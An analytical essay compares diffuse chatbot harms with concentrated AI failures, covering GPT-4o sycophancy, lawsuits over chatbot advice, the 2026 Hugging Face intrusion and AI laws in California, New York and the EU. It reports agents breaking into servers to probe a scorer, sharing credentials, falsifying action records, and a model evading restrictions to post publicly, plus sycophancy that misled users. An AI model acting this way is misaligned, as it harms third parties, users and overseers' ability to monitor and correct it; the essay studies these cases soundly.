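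OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives rates per user instead of per conversation. It estimates that 0.15 percent of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07 percent show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. These groups overlap. Sharma and colleagues put ChatGPT's audience at over 800 million people a week, which would mean about 1.2 million people in the first group and 560,000 in the second.

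OpenAI warns that such rare signs are difficult to measure. Suppose, for example, that 0.05 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning, and a detector flags all of them along with 0.1 percent of everyone else. The measured rate would be 0.15 percent, and two out of three people flagged would be false alarms. A detector can also miss people, so the true rate could be higher than the measured one.

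Even a perfect count would only measure how many people were in distress while they used ChatGPT, and many people are in distress without it. In a 2024 survey of US students that Cachia and colleagues cite, 11 percent said they had considered suicide in the past year. That figure isn't directly comparable with signs of suicidal planning in a single week, but it means that any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal, whatever effect the product has on them.

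The harm depends on whether ChatGPT makes these people safer or puts them in more danger, which OpenAI's figures don't show. If it raised the risk of death for each of the 1.2 million by one in 100,000 in the week they show such signs, it would cause 12 deaths a week, or about 620 a year, and lowering the risk by the same amount would prevent as many.

The company also estimates that, in conversations about suicide and self-harm, an update reduced the share of replies that fell short of its standards by 65 percent. This does not show how common such replies were, because the figure fits both a fall from 30 percent to about 10 and a fall from 3 percent to about 1. The difference matters a great deal for any comparison with catastrophes, because even limited aggregation counts deaths by suicide in full.

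### From the average to the tail

Making chatbots a little more honest might reduce the mild average effects, and safeguards for people in crisis might prevent some of the rare severe cases. The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose gave a reason to connect the two problems. He pointed out that many people at low risk can produce more cases of a disease than a few people at high risk. A measure that greatly benefits a population may therefore do very little for any one person. Rose called this the prevention paradox.

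In an invented version for chatbots, one million vulnerable users each face a one-in-10,000 risk of a grave outcome, and 499 million others each face a one-in-a-million risk. We would expect about 100 cases among the vulnerable users and 499 among the rest. A company that fully protected the vulnerable group but no one else would prevent about a sixth of the cases.

A slight shift across a whole population can also put many more people in serious danger. If a trait such as proneness to delusion is normally distributed, and people more than three standard deviations above the average are in serious danger, then 0.135 percent of the population is in danger. If everyone moves up by 0.2 standard deviations, the share above the same threshold rises to 0.256 percent, nearly twice as many. Among 500 million people, about 600,000 more would be in danger, although hardly anyone would have noticed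 a change in themselves.

This is only an illustration. The shift of 0.2 matches the size of the effect on social satisfaction in the three-week trial, but no one has shown that flattery moves proneness to delusion by that amount, or at all. The illustration also assumes that everyone moves equally. The last column of the table shows what happens if a randomly chosen tenth of people move by two standard deviations and the rest don't move, which raises the average by the same 0.2.

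| Danger line, in standard deviations above the old average | Share beyond it at first | After everyone moves by 0.2 | After a tenth of people move by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.28% | 3.59% | 7.05% |
| 3 | 0.135% | 0.256% | 1.71% |
| 4 | 0.0032% | 0.0072% | 0.23% |

With the danger threshold at three, the same average effect can either double the number of people in danger or raise it almost thirteenfold. That number could also stay the same or fall, for instance if a chatbot flattered ordinary users but sent people in crisis to a doctor. So we can infer little about the severe cases from an average effect unless we also know how the effect varies between people.

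Current trials are too small to show whether a shift puts more people at the extreme. If the four groups in the three-week trial were equal in size, each had about 341 people. On the assumptions above, we would expect 0.5 people beyond three standard deviations in an unaffected group and 0.9 in a group that had shifted, a difference too small for any statistical test to detect in groups of that size.

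The evidence on how evenly the effects are spread is indirect. Cheng and colleagues found that flattery influenced people similarly across ages, personalities and levels of experience with AI, as we would expect from a general shift. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with signs of vulnerability tended to have more potential for harm, which suggests that severe cases are more concentrated. Both could be true, because they measured different outcomes. If the risk is concentrated enough, safeguards for vulnerable users will do more good than a small improvement for everyone.

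Rose's point still matters to people who think small harms can never outweigh grave ones. Even if they don't count the small shift in each ordinary user as a harm, they can still want to prevent it because it pushes more people past the threshold for grave harm.

### Multiplying by a billion

An aggregationist will want a total. The simplest way to get one is to take the loss of 0.19 points in social satisfaction and treat the seven-point scale as though it measured the whole of a person's well-being, from zero at the bottom to one at the top. For a billion users over a year, the loss would be

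$$10^9 \times \frac{0.19}{6} \approx 32 \text{ million QALYs}$$

At 40 QALYs per death, that loss is as bad as about 800,000 deaths a year. This number is not credible, for reasons that apply to nearly every effect these trials measured.

Few users get as much exposure as the trial's participants, who had a personal conversation every other day. Many people use chatbots mainly for work or to look things up. When Kirk and colleagues surveyed their participants before the trial, 8 percent had been using AI weekly for companionship or emotional support, and 4 percent daily. We also can't assume that half the exposure has half the effect, because in the same trial, moderately relationship-seeking versions produced more attachment than the most extreme one.

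The duration is also a guess. Three weeks of data is too little to show whether the loss of satisfaction would deepen over a year, hold steady or vanish as people got used to the chatbot. People might also soon return to normal if the flattery stopped, but that is a separate question.

Satisfaction with social interactions is also only one part of well-being, and people in the trial felt better after talking to the flattering chatbot than after talking to the neutral one. If a tenth of users get the full dose, the effect averages a quarter of its measured size over the year, and social satisfaction makes up a tenth of well-being, the total falls by a factor of 400, to about 79,000 QALYs, equivalent to 2,000 deaths. There is a little evidence for the first fraction and none for the other two, so the true total could easily be ten times larger or smaller.

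The comparison with a neutral chatbot measures only the harm from flattery, so the total cannot show whether people would be better off without chatbots. That would require counting the benefits too. Multiplying the Flourish result by a billion would make chatbots look like one of the greatest advances in the history of mental health, which is no more believable than the estimate of 800,000 deaths.

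Limited aggregationists can ignore most of this arithmetic. Even the unadjusted figure is less than 12 days of healthy life lost per user per year. If a claim has to involve at least a year of healthy life to count against a death, as in the earlier illustration, a user would need more than 31 years of continuous flattery to reach that threshold.

Finally, the models tested are old. Cheng and colleagues ran their tests between March and August 2025, and their version of GPT-4o dated from November 2024, before the update that OpenAI withdrew for flattering people too much. The trial of relationship-seeking AI used Llama-3.1-70B, which was far smaller than the leading models even then. According to ScienceAlert, Anthropic and OpenAI did not comment directly on the *Science* paper but pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. The measured rates of flattery may therefore be out of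 date, and it would be unfair to judge the models of late 2026 by them without new tests.

Measurements of how flattery affects people should stay valid for longer, since people change more slowly than software, but newer models might be better at flattery. Kirk and colleagues rated 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that relationship-seeking behavior had risen by almost one point a year on a ten-point scale. By 2025 the typical model was a little over halfway from Llama's default behavior to the level at which people in the trial became most attached.

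## Whether the failures so far were noticed and undone

The best-documented failures since 2025 do not fit well with the assumption that developers can reverse a diffuse harm by fixing the system, while a concentrated disaster is permanent. Hugging Face stopped a serious intrusion within days, whereas a milder form of flattery stayed in ChatGPT for months after OpenAI had withdrawn the most flattering version. To compare such cases, we need to know how soon somebody noticed the failure, how soon the developer corrected it, who was still worse off afterward, and what the developer learned. Correcting the system is only the first of the three levels of recovery, and it may not help people the system has already harmed.

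### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff could see from early usage and user feedback that the model was not behaving as they wanted. That night they changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery quickly, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI recognized the fault about three days after the release began and removed it after about five, which is fast for a product with 500 million weekly users.

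OpenAI could have caught the fault before release. In a review that May, it explained how training produced the flattery and why testing missed it. In the later stages of training, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer replies that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked like an improvement by itself.

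An invented example shows how a modest change in the signals could tip a model into flattery. Suppose an honest reply beats a flattering one by one point on the main signal, while the flattering reply wins by two points on users' ratings. If the ratings make up a share $w$ of the total score, training favors flattery when

$$2w > 1 - w$$

This holds once $w$ exceeds one third. Raising the share from 30 to 36 percent would reverse the direction in which training pushes the model.

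The model generally did well on OpenAI's automated tests of its behavior, but none of the company's pre-launch tests specifically measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned harm by malicious users. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and trusted them over the experts. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to treat such faults as reasons to block a launch.

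A small trial is normally an easy way to learn about a system before releasing it widely, but this one had the same defect as the training because both relied on what users liked at the time. A trial ten times as large would probably have made OpenAI more confident in the same wrong conclusion. OpenAI accepted in its first account of the episode that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

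Neither account estimates how many people acted on bad advice during those five days. The rollback could not help a user who had already quit a job or ended a friendship because ChatGPT encouraged it.

### What the rollback left in place

The update was a sudden change, and people notice changes much more easily than faults that have always been there. Anyone who had used ChatGPT the week before could see that it had become more flattering, but nobody could make that comparison for the flattery that was already present. Cheng and colleagues, for example, measured flattery in a version of GPT-4o older than the update. OpenAI's staff had also been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before the release.

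The milder fault may have done more harm in total because it lasted longer. Suppose, for illustration, that the update did ten times as much harm per day as the ordinary version. In five days, it would have done as much harm as 50 days of ordinary flattery. After the rollback, GPT-4o remained ChatGPT's default model for another 100 days, until GPT-5 replaced it in August 2025. On these numbers, the flattery that remained would have done twice as much harm as the update.

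Many users protested at losing GPT-4o, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Some users may have had good reasons to prefer it, but others may have become dependent on it, like the participants in the trial by Kirk and colleagues who came to want a chatbot more while liking it less. Either way, a company that has the technical means to withdraw a model may find that its customers don't want it to.

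OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, 290 days after it finished rolling back the update. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer, had died the day before, according to Black Enterprise's *OpenAI Sued After ChatGPT Allegedly Coached A User To Stop Seizure Medication* (2026). Her parents allege in a lawsuit that GPT-4o advised her to reduce and then stop taking her epilepsy medication, and encouraged her to hide this from her doctors. OpenAI called the case "incredibly heartbreaking" and said that newer models are better at recognizing when someone needs urgent help.

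*ChatGPT помог женщине с эпилепсией тайно от врача отказаться от лекарства*, from the Russian news site The Insider, reports that The New York Times obtained Wan's conversations with the chatbot. She told it at least 158 times that she was anxious about coming off the drug. The official cause of death was sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. These records are stronger evidence than the complaint alone, but they cannot prove that she would have lived if the chatbot had answered differently.

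Another couple sued OpenAI in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son, Adam Raine, to take his own life. OpenAI denies responsibility and blames his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. Adam died on April 11, 2025, two weeks before the faulty update. Neither his death nor Wan's occurred while that update was in use, so if the allegations are true, the most serious harm came from versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI considered normal.

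The number of lawsuits is a poor measure of how often this happens. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026 and that private plaintiffs brought five more complaints that week. But the eight states share the same lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, so they are not eight independent findings. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents some of the private plaintiffs, announced three suits that month, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. These are also allegations made by parties to the dispute.

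There is some evidence that later models behave better. In April 2026, researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London concluded that GPT-4o tended to support users' delusions, even when users asked about giving up psychiatric drugs. The Insider reports that GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, broke off such conversations and recommended getting help. OpenAI seems to have learned how to reduce the problem, but it took far longer than five days, and some users kept the old model in the meantime.

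### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit security flaws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* describes the attack as the most severe activity of its kind the company has identified from its models. Of these cases, it is the closest to a concentrated disaster, though it was nowhere near a catastrophe.

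OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team saw an agent communicating through an unauthorized channel and agents reaching the internet without permission, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided the test did not need to stop, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. A week later, the agents' activity caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team rebuilt the service and restarted the tests without understanding what the agents were doing, and by July 8 agents had found another way to communicate.

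The main attack took place from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face noticed it before OpenAI did and stopped it, then announced it on July 16 without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. On July 19, an alert in OpenAI's own systems prompted an investigation, which traced the attack to its agents on July 20. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that when OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials involved, Hugging Face had already done so.

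The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained credentials and some internal data, downloaded four private code repositories, and copied private test data into a public dataset. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had found no evidence of tampering with the models and datasets it hosts for the public, but was still checking whether the attack had affected customers' data. According to a July disclosure by OpenAI (2026), the agents also used accounts on four other services.

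After the attack on Hugging Face ended, agents turned back to OpenAI's own network. They gained read access to 956 stored secrets and administrator access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

Hugging Face closed the route the agents had used, rebuilt the compromised servers and replaced the exposed credentials. OpenAI stopped the test runs and later deactivated the research model, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. These steps restored the systems fairly well, but they could not make copied code or test data secret again. Switching off the model was not enough either, because agents had left behind a means of access. Axios reported that another OpenAI model found and used it during a separate test on July 19.

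Safeguards against misuse also hindered the response. Hugging Face first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. It then turned to a model it could run on its own machines, which it says let it do in hours what would usually take days.

### What OpenAI learned from the intrusion

An outside investigation concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, not to get the answers, as OpenAI initially believed. Two researchers from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined more than a thousand records of the agents' reasoning and actions. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports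 that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many of these agents had impossible tasks. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the answers, but they expected the scorer to reject answers that they had not found in the intended way.

Hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed this reason for attacking. The agents were wrong about the scorer, which did not check how they had found their answers, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

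Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, argues that companies can revise their accounts of an incident without this being a failure, as long as they date the corrections and make them openly. This is fair, and OpenAI deserves some credit for giving outsiders so much access. But the three investigators spent only six days at OpenAI and did not examine its planned fixes. The evidence that those fixes work comes mostly from OpenAI.

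OpenAI now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' reasoning whenever they use tools in training or tests. If the monitoring raises its most severe kind of alert and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. However, it used hindsight from the investigation to make the monitor better at recognizing these kinds of behavior, so a new kind of failure would be a harder test.

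OpenAI also found that the instructions and controls it uses in its public products can make the model over a hundred times less likely to compromise computer systems in the same kind of test. The danger may not fall a hundredfold, though, because one agent may be enough to cause a serious breach when agents share discoveries. In July, one agent found working credentials and shared them, and hundreds of others then joined in.

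### A model that OpenAI paused in time

OpenAI handled another failure earlier in 2026 more successfully. A small number of its staff were using, under supervision, a new model that could work alone for very long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case in which they told the model to post its results only to an internal chat. The model spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and posted the results on a public website. Earlier models had given up when they met such restrictions.

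OpenAI paused use of the model, built new tests from the failures, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long tasks. It also added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions, because each step could look acceptable even when the result was not. OpenAI then retested the model in some of the situations where it had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access, and said several weeks later that it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards since.

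This is good evidence for iterative deployment on a small scale. OpenAI learned something its earlier tests had not revealed, and could act on it before many people had access. Still, even this failure had an effect OpenAI could not reverse. The results concerned a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six successive record-setting entries cited the method. This leak was harmless and even useful, but if the model had published something dangerous, withdrawing it would have been just as ineffective.

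OpenAI published this account on July 20, the same day it traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. The company had already learned a relevant lesson, but it deliberately left the new safeguards off in the test that led to the attack because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them.

### Comparing the cases

| Failure | Time to recognize it | Time to correct it | Who may still be worse off | Main lesson |
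|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | 3 days | 5 days | Users who acted on its advice | Users' ratings can reward flattery |
| Flattery that remained in GPT-4o | OpenAI knew of the risk before the update | 290 days from the rollback to the model's removal | Users it misled and, if the lawsuits are right, bereaved families | A rollback can restore a version that is also faulty |
| Hugging Face intrusion | 9 days from the main attack, nearly 8 weeks from the first sign | OpenAI began stopping the test runs 8 days after the main attack began | Hugging Face and others whose data the agents exposed | Internal tests need safeguards too |
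| Long-running model | OpenAI gave no figure | OpenAI restored access after a pause of unstated length | Hardly anyone | Judging single actions can miss a harmful sequence |

OpenAI took longer to recognize the intrusion than the flattering update, although the intrusion was a single dramatic event and the flattery was spread over millions of conversations. Those conversations were private, but any of the product's millions of users could complain about them. Few people were watching the test in which the agents acted. A failure's visibility seems to matter more for detection than whether its harm is diffuse.

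Training rewarded the wrong thing in both the flattering chatbot and the dangerous agents. Users' ratings rewarded agreement in 2025, and in 2026 some agents received high scores during training for solving tasks by breaking into parts of their environment. OpenAI thinks this may have contributed to the attack. Developers could therefore learn from a flattering chatbot that an agent's high score may conceal bad behavior.

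But OpenAI had publicly drawn that lesson more than a year before the attack and still missed the problem in its agents. In both cases, OpenAI also went ahead despite an early warning, from expert testers in 2025 and from a monitoring tool in June 2026. This suggests that $p_0 - p_1$ in the inequality about early release depends on whether companies act on what they learn, as well as on whether the lesson is relevant. The problem remained in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra partly because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope.

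### Do people recover when the system does?

A chatbot's influence on users may fade or last after its developer corrects it, and persuasion experiments give some idea of which is more likely. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had people in the United Kingdom discuss political issues with AI models that argued for a particular view. A month later, between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate persuasive effect remained.

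If the effect kept fading at that rate, about 16 percent would remain after two months and 6 percent after three. But the result after one month would be the same if 40 percent of the effect were permanent and the rest disappeared quickly, so one follow-up can't distinguish these possibilities.

Costello, Pennycook and Rand followed people for longer in *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024). An AI model argued with believers in conspiracy theories, using evidence against the specific theory each person held. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction was just as large two months later. The lasting effect was a benefit in this case, but it shows that a short conversation can change someone's mind for months. Neither experiment tested flattery. A flattering chatbot usually supports what a user already believes, and the user may keep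 reinforcing that belief without it.

People can also lose skills. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) examines four Polish centers that began using AI to help doctors find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In colonoscopies performed without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients in the three months before the centers introduced it, and in 22.4 percent of 648 patients in the three months after. If lost skill caused the whole drop of six percentage points, doctors missed adenomas in about 39 patients that they would have caught before.

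That is a big assumption, because the researchers compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI. The mix of patients, the doctors' workload or something else could also have changed. The centers performed 1,382 examinations in the second period, with and without AI, compared with 795 in the first. Doctors who had AI assistance in the second period found adenomas in only 25.3 percent of patients, which was also fewer than before. Unless the AI made doctors worse even while they were using it, this suggests that part of the drop had another cause. The size of the drop is also uncertain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5 points.

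The study also did not test whether doctors would regain their skill after working without AI for a while. They might recover it quickly, but that would be too late for a patient whose missed adenoma had become cancer.

Lost skills would also matter for future AI failures, because people need both judgment and reliable records to notice them. The July investigators could reconstruct what the agents did because they could read their reasoning. But at least 20 percent of the agents in their data showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the records contained small falsifications, according to Wijk and colleagues. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, not people.

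In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". These cases can neither confirm nor refute that fear. None was an unrecoverable catastrophe, and each time people could still stop the system and investigate what had happened, so we cannot learn from them how a failure would unfold if people lost that ability.

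## How laws and company policies count the two kinds of harm

Lawmakers and AI companies have already decided which harms to count. Two invented failures illustrate their choices. In the hospital case, an AI agent working without supervision sabotages a hospital network, and 60 patients die in one night. In the chatbot case, a chatbot encourages vulnerable users to harm themselves or stop taking their medicine, and 600 of them die at different times over a year. Under California's main law on advanced AI, the hospital case is a catastrophe but the chatbot case very probably isn't, even though ten times as many people die in it.

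### Single incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations. The text, archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, committing a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

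The hospital case meets all these conditions, so the developer would have 15 days to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if people were still in imminent danger.

The chatbot case has no obvious single incident. Since the law does not define "incident", a lawyer could argue that releasing the faulty chatbot was one, but would also have to show one of the three kinds of conduct. Bad medical advice is not among them, and encouraging a suicide is usually a different crime from murder. Even if a chatbot gave 60 people the same wrong advice about a chemical leak and they all died that night, the conduct requirement would probably exclude their deaths too.

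Developers must also report a loss of control of a frontier model that causes even one death or injury. But the law does not define "loss of control", and the phrase would be an odd way to describe a chatbot that behaves exactly as it was trained to.

An earlier draft of the law might have covered the chatbot case. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* quotes a version that counted harm to more than 100 people from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability. Hundreds of deaths caused by one chatbot in the same way could well be a course of conduct. In the final law, legislators halved the number of victims required but dropped the wording that might have allowed scattered victims to be counted together.

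New York's RAISE Act changed in a similar way. The version that legislators passed in June 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), defined "critical harm" as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damages. The harm didn't have to come from a single incident, but it had to involve a weapon of mass destruction, or conduct by an AI model that would be a crime involving intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a human did it. The 600 deaths might have qualified if a human who gave the same advice would have been criminally reckless. That version also banned releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

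Governor Kathy Hochul then proposed replacing the bill with wording taken almost directly from California's law, and legislators negotiated some stronger provisions back in, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025). She signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026)). The text published by the New York State Senate adopts California's definition of catastrophic risk, including the requirement that the harm come from a single incident. Developers must report within 72 hours, much sooner than California requires, but the final version drops the ban on risky releases and cuts the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

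Neither law exactly follows full or limited aggregation. Within one incident, both laws add up harms to different people, and 51 serious injuries count as much as 51 deaths. They also add up money without any minimum loss per person. If an AI agent stole $2.10 from each of 500 million bank accounts in one cyberattack, the total would be $1.05 billion, so the theft would count as a catastrophe. Both laws can therefore treat many trivial property losses in one incident as a catastrophe, but they don't add up deaths from separate incidents.

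The laws do give some weight to recoverability. Developers in both states must report a model that deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if it harms nobody, provided that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. They need not report deception in tests designed to elicit it. That exception may not cover the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during a test of hacking. But the reporting rule may not cover it either, because the agents seem to have been deceiving an automated scorer rather than OpenAI's staff.

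### Reach and scale in European law

The European Union's AI Act counts diffuse harm more readily, because its definition of systemic risk sets no minimum number of deaths and does not require the harm to come from a single event. The European Commission's *Article 3*, which reproduces the text as it stood in May 2026, defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' "reach" or negative effects on public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model.

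The main obstacle for the chatbot case is the requirement that the risk be specific to advanced capabilities. A company could argue that much weaker models also flatter their users and give bad advice. A regulator could answer that only a very capable model is persuasive enough for millions of people to confide in it. The Act's preamble gives the regulator some support. *Recital 110*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists the spread of false content and serious consequences for public health among possible systemic risks, and adds that these risks increase with "model capabilities and model reach".

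In July 2025 the EU published a voluntary Code of Practice to help developers comply. Developers who sign it must always assess four systemic risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation includes strategically distorting what large populations believe or do, so the code is the clearest example of a rule that lists a diffuse harm alongside catastrophes. But the category may not cover ordinary sycophancy, because a chatbot that flatters people only because they rated flattery highly probably isn't acting strategically.

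The AI Act also defines a serious incident, which includes any death that an AI system "directly or indirectly" led to. Developers of models with systemic risk must report incidents, according to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 3 key definitions*. Both invented failures would count, and the chatbot's developer might have to file as many as 600 reports. Each grave harm therefore counts whether or not the victims die together, as both full and limited aggregationists would want. Disruption to critical infrastructure, however, counts only if it is serious and irreversible.

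A company can report only the deaths it learns about and can connect to its product. It may also be unsure what the definition requires. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Act leaves many terms undefined or vague, that this has drawn broad criticism from industry, and that the Commission has proposed guidance to clarify the terms.

A separate definition covers a "widespread infringement", which is conduct that breaks EU law protecting individuals and harms the collective interests of people in several member states. Nobody has to suffer a grave loss, but flattery that is otherwise legal would not qualify however many countries it reached.

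| Rule | Hospital case: 60 deaths in one night | Chatbot case: 600 deaths over a year |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier draft of SB 53 | Too few victims for a catastrophe | Possibly a catastrophe, as a course of conduct |
| SB 53 as enacted | Catastrophe | Very probably not |
| RAISE Act as first passed | Too few victims for critical harm, but probably reportable | Possibly critical harm |
| RAISE Act as amended | Catastrophe | Very probably not |
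| EU definition of a serious incident | Serious incident | Each death that someone can link to the chatbot |

### What companies promise

Companies have set higher thresholds in their own policies. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework and defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Neither invented failure would have reached that level. To decide which risks to track, OpenAI also asked whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy, which is close to the position that failures should be judged by how recoverable they are.

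The same revision removed persuasion from the list of tracked risks. OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave and how customers may use them. Nine days later, it began releasing the GPT-4o update that flattered users. Persuasion and flattery are different faults, but each can do a little harm in a very large number of conversations, and neither was then a tracked risk that could stop a release under the framework.

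Google DeepMind made the opposite choice that September, when it added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, which also covers cyberattacks and biological weapons. The addition applies to models that could cause severe harm by systematically changing people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings.

OpenAI's promise to block launches over faults like those in the GPT-4o update also covers hallucination (making up facts), deception and unreliability. The company had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mostly to track progress. This is a considerable change, because a fault can now stop a release even if nobody expects it to kill anyone. OpenAI also promised to act on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals" even when trials with users looked good. But it set no numerical threshold, so an outsider would find it hard to show that the company had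 broken its promise.

The law supports promises about catastrophic risks more strongly than promises about sycophancy. California and New York require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it. In New York, a developer that breaks its framework can face a penalty. As the laws define them, these frameworks do not cover a promise not to release a sycophantic model, although a misleading promise might still violate consumer law.

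### Are single-event thresholds a good idea?

A threshold based on one event is easier to enforce because a reporting deadline needs a clear starting point. In the hospital case, a 72-hour deadline would start when the developer had good reason to believe that a reportable incident had occurred. In the chatbot case, the developer might learn of one death from a lawsuit and not know for months whether it was part of a pattern.

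The cause of a single event is also usually easier to establish. Investigators could find out what the agent did from the hospital network's records. Suppose the chatbot has 500 million users, 50,000 of whom would have died by suicide that year anyway. Even if all 600 additional deaths were suicides, the total would rise by only 1.2 percent, and a recession or a change in who used the product could have the same effect. It would be unfair to punish a developer for failing to report a pattern that nobody could detect.

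Sudden harms also leave less room for correction. If the chatbot causes 50 deaths a month and the developer fixes it after three months, the fix prevents 450 deaths over the next nine months. The hospital case allows no such correction. Legislators may also reasonably leave diffuse harms to other laws. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*, most state AI laws concentrate on bias, discrimination or consumer deception, and the RAISE Act leaves people's rights under other laws intact.

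But the developer must look for the pattern to fix the chatbot after three months, and neither state's definition of catastrophic risk gives the developer a reason to look. Under the single-incident rule, if twelve separate incidents killed 50 people each, none would pass the threshold, even though 600 people would have died.

Catastrophe aversion does not easily explain this. If we again treat the badness of $d$ deaths as $d^{\gamma}$, and each death in the chatbot case as a separate event, the hospital case is worse only if

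$$60^{\gamma} > 600$$

which requires $\gamma$ to be above about 1.56. That is a very strong aversion to people dying together, and Rheinberger's study of road accidents found none.

The arguments for using single events are good ones for emergency reporting. They are much weaker for deciding which risks a developer has to study before release, because that decision doesn't need a 72-hour deadline and a developer can investigate a pattern before anyone has proved it. The earlier drafts in California and New York suggest that legislators could have covered both kinds of harm. They could have set a slower process for a course of conduct, such as a yearly estimate of deaths and serious injuries.

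### Injuries that only a group can prove

Class actions let courts add up small losses. One or a few people sue on behalf of many others with similar claims. If a fault cost each of 500 million users $3, none of them would find it worth hiring a lawyer, but together they would have lost $1.5 billion. A successful class action makes the company pay for the total loss, which is what a full aggregationist would recommend.

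Suing as a group can also help when the injuries are grave but nobody can tell which ones the company caused. A civil court normally requires a plaintiff to show that the defendant more likely than not caused her loss. Suppose 1,500 people die after long conversations with a chatbot about suicide, and good evidence shows that 900 of them would have died anyway. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 30, so it almost certainly does not explain the other 600 deaths. But for any one victim, the probability that the chatbot made the difference is

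$$\frac{600}{1{,}500} = 40\%$$

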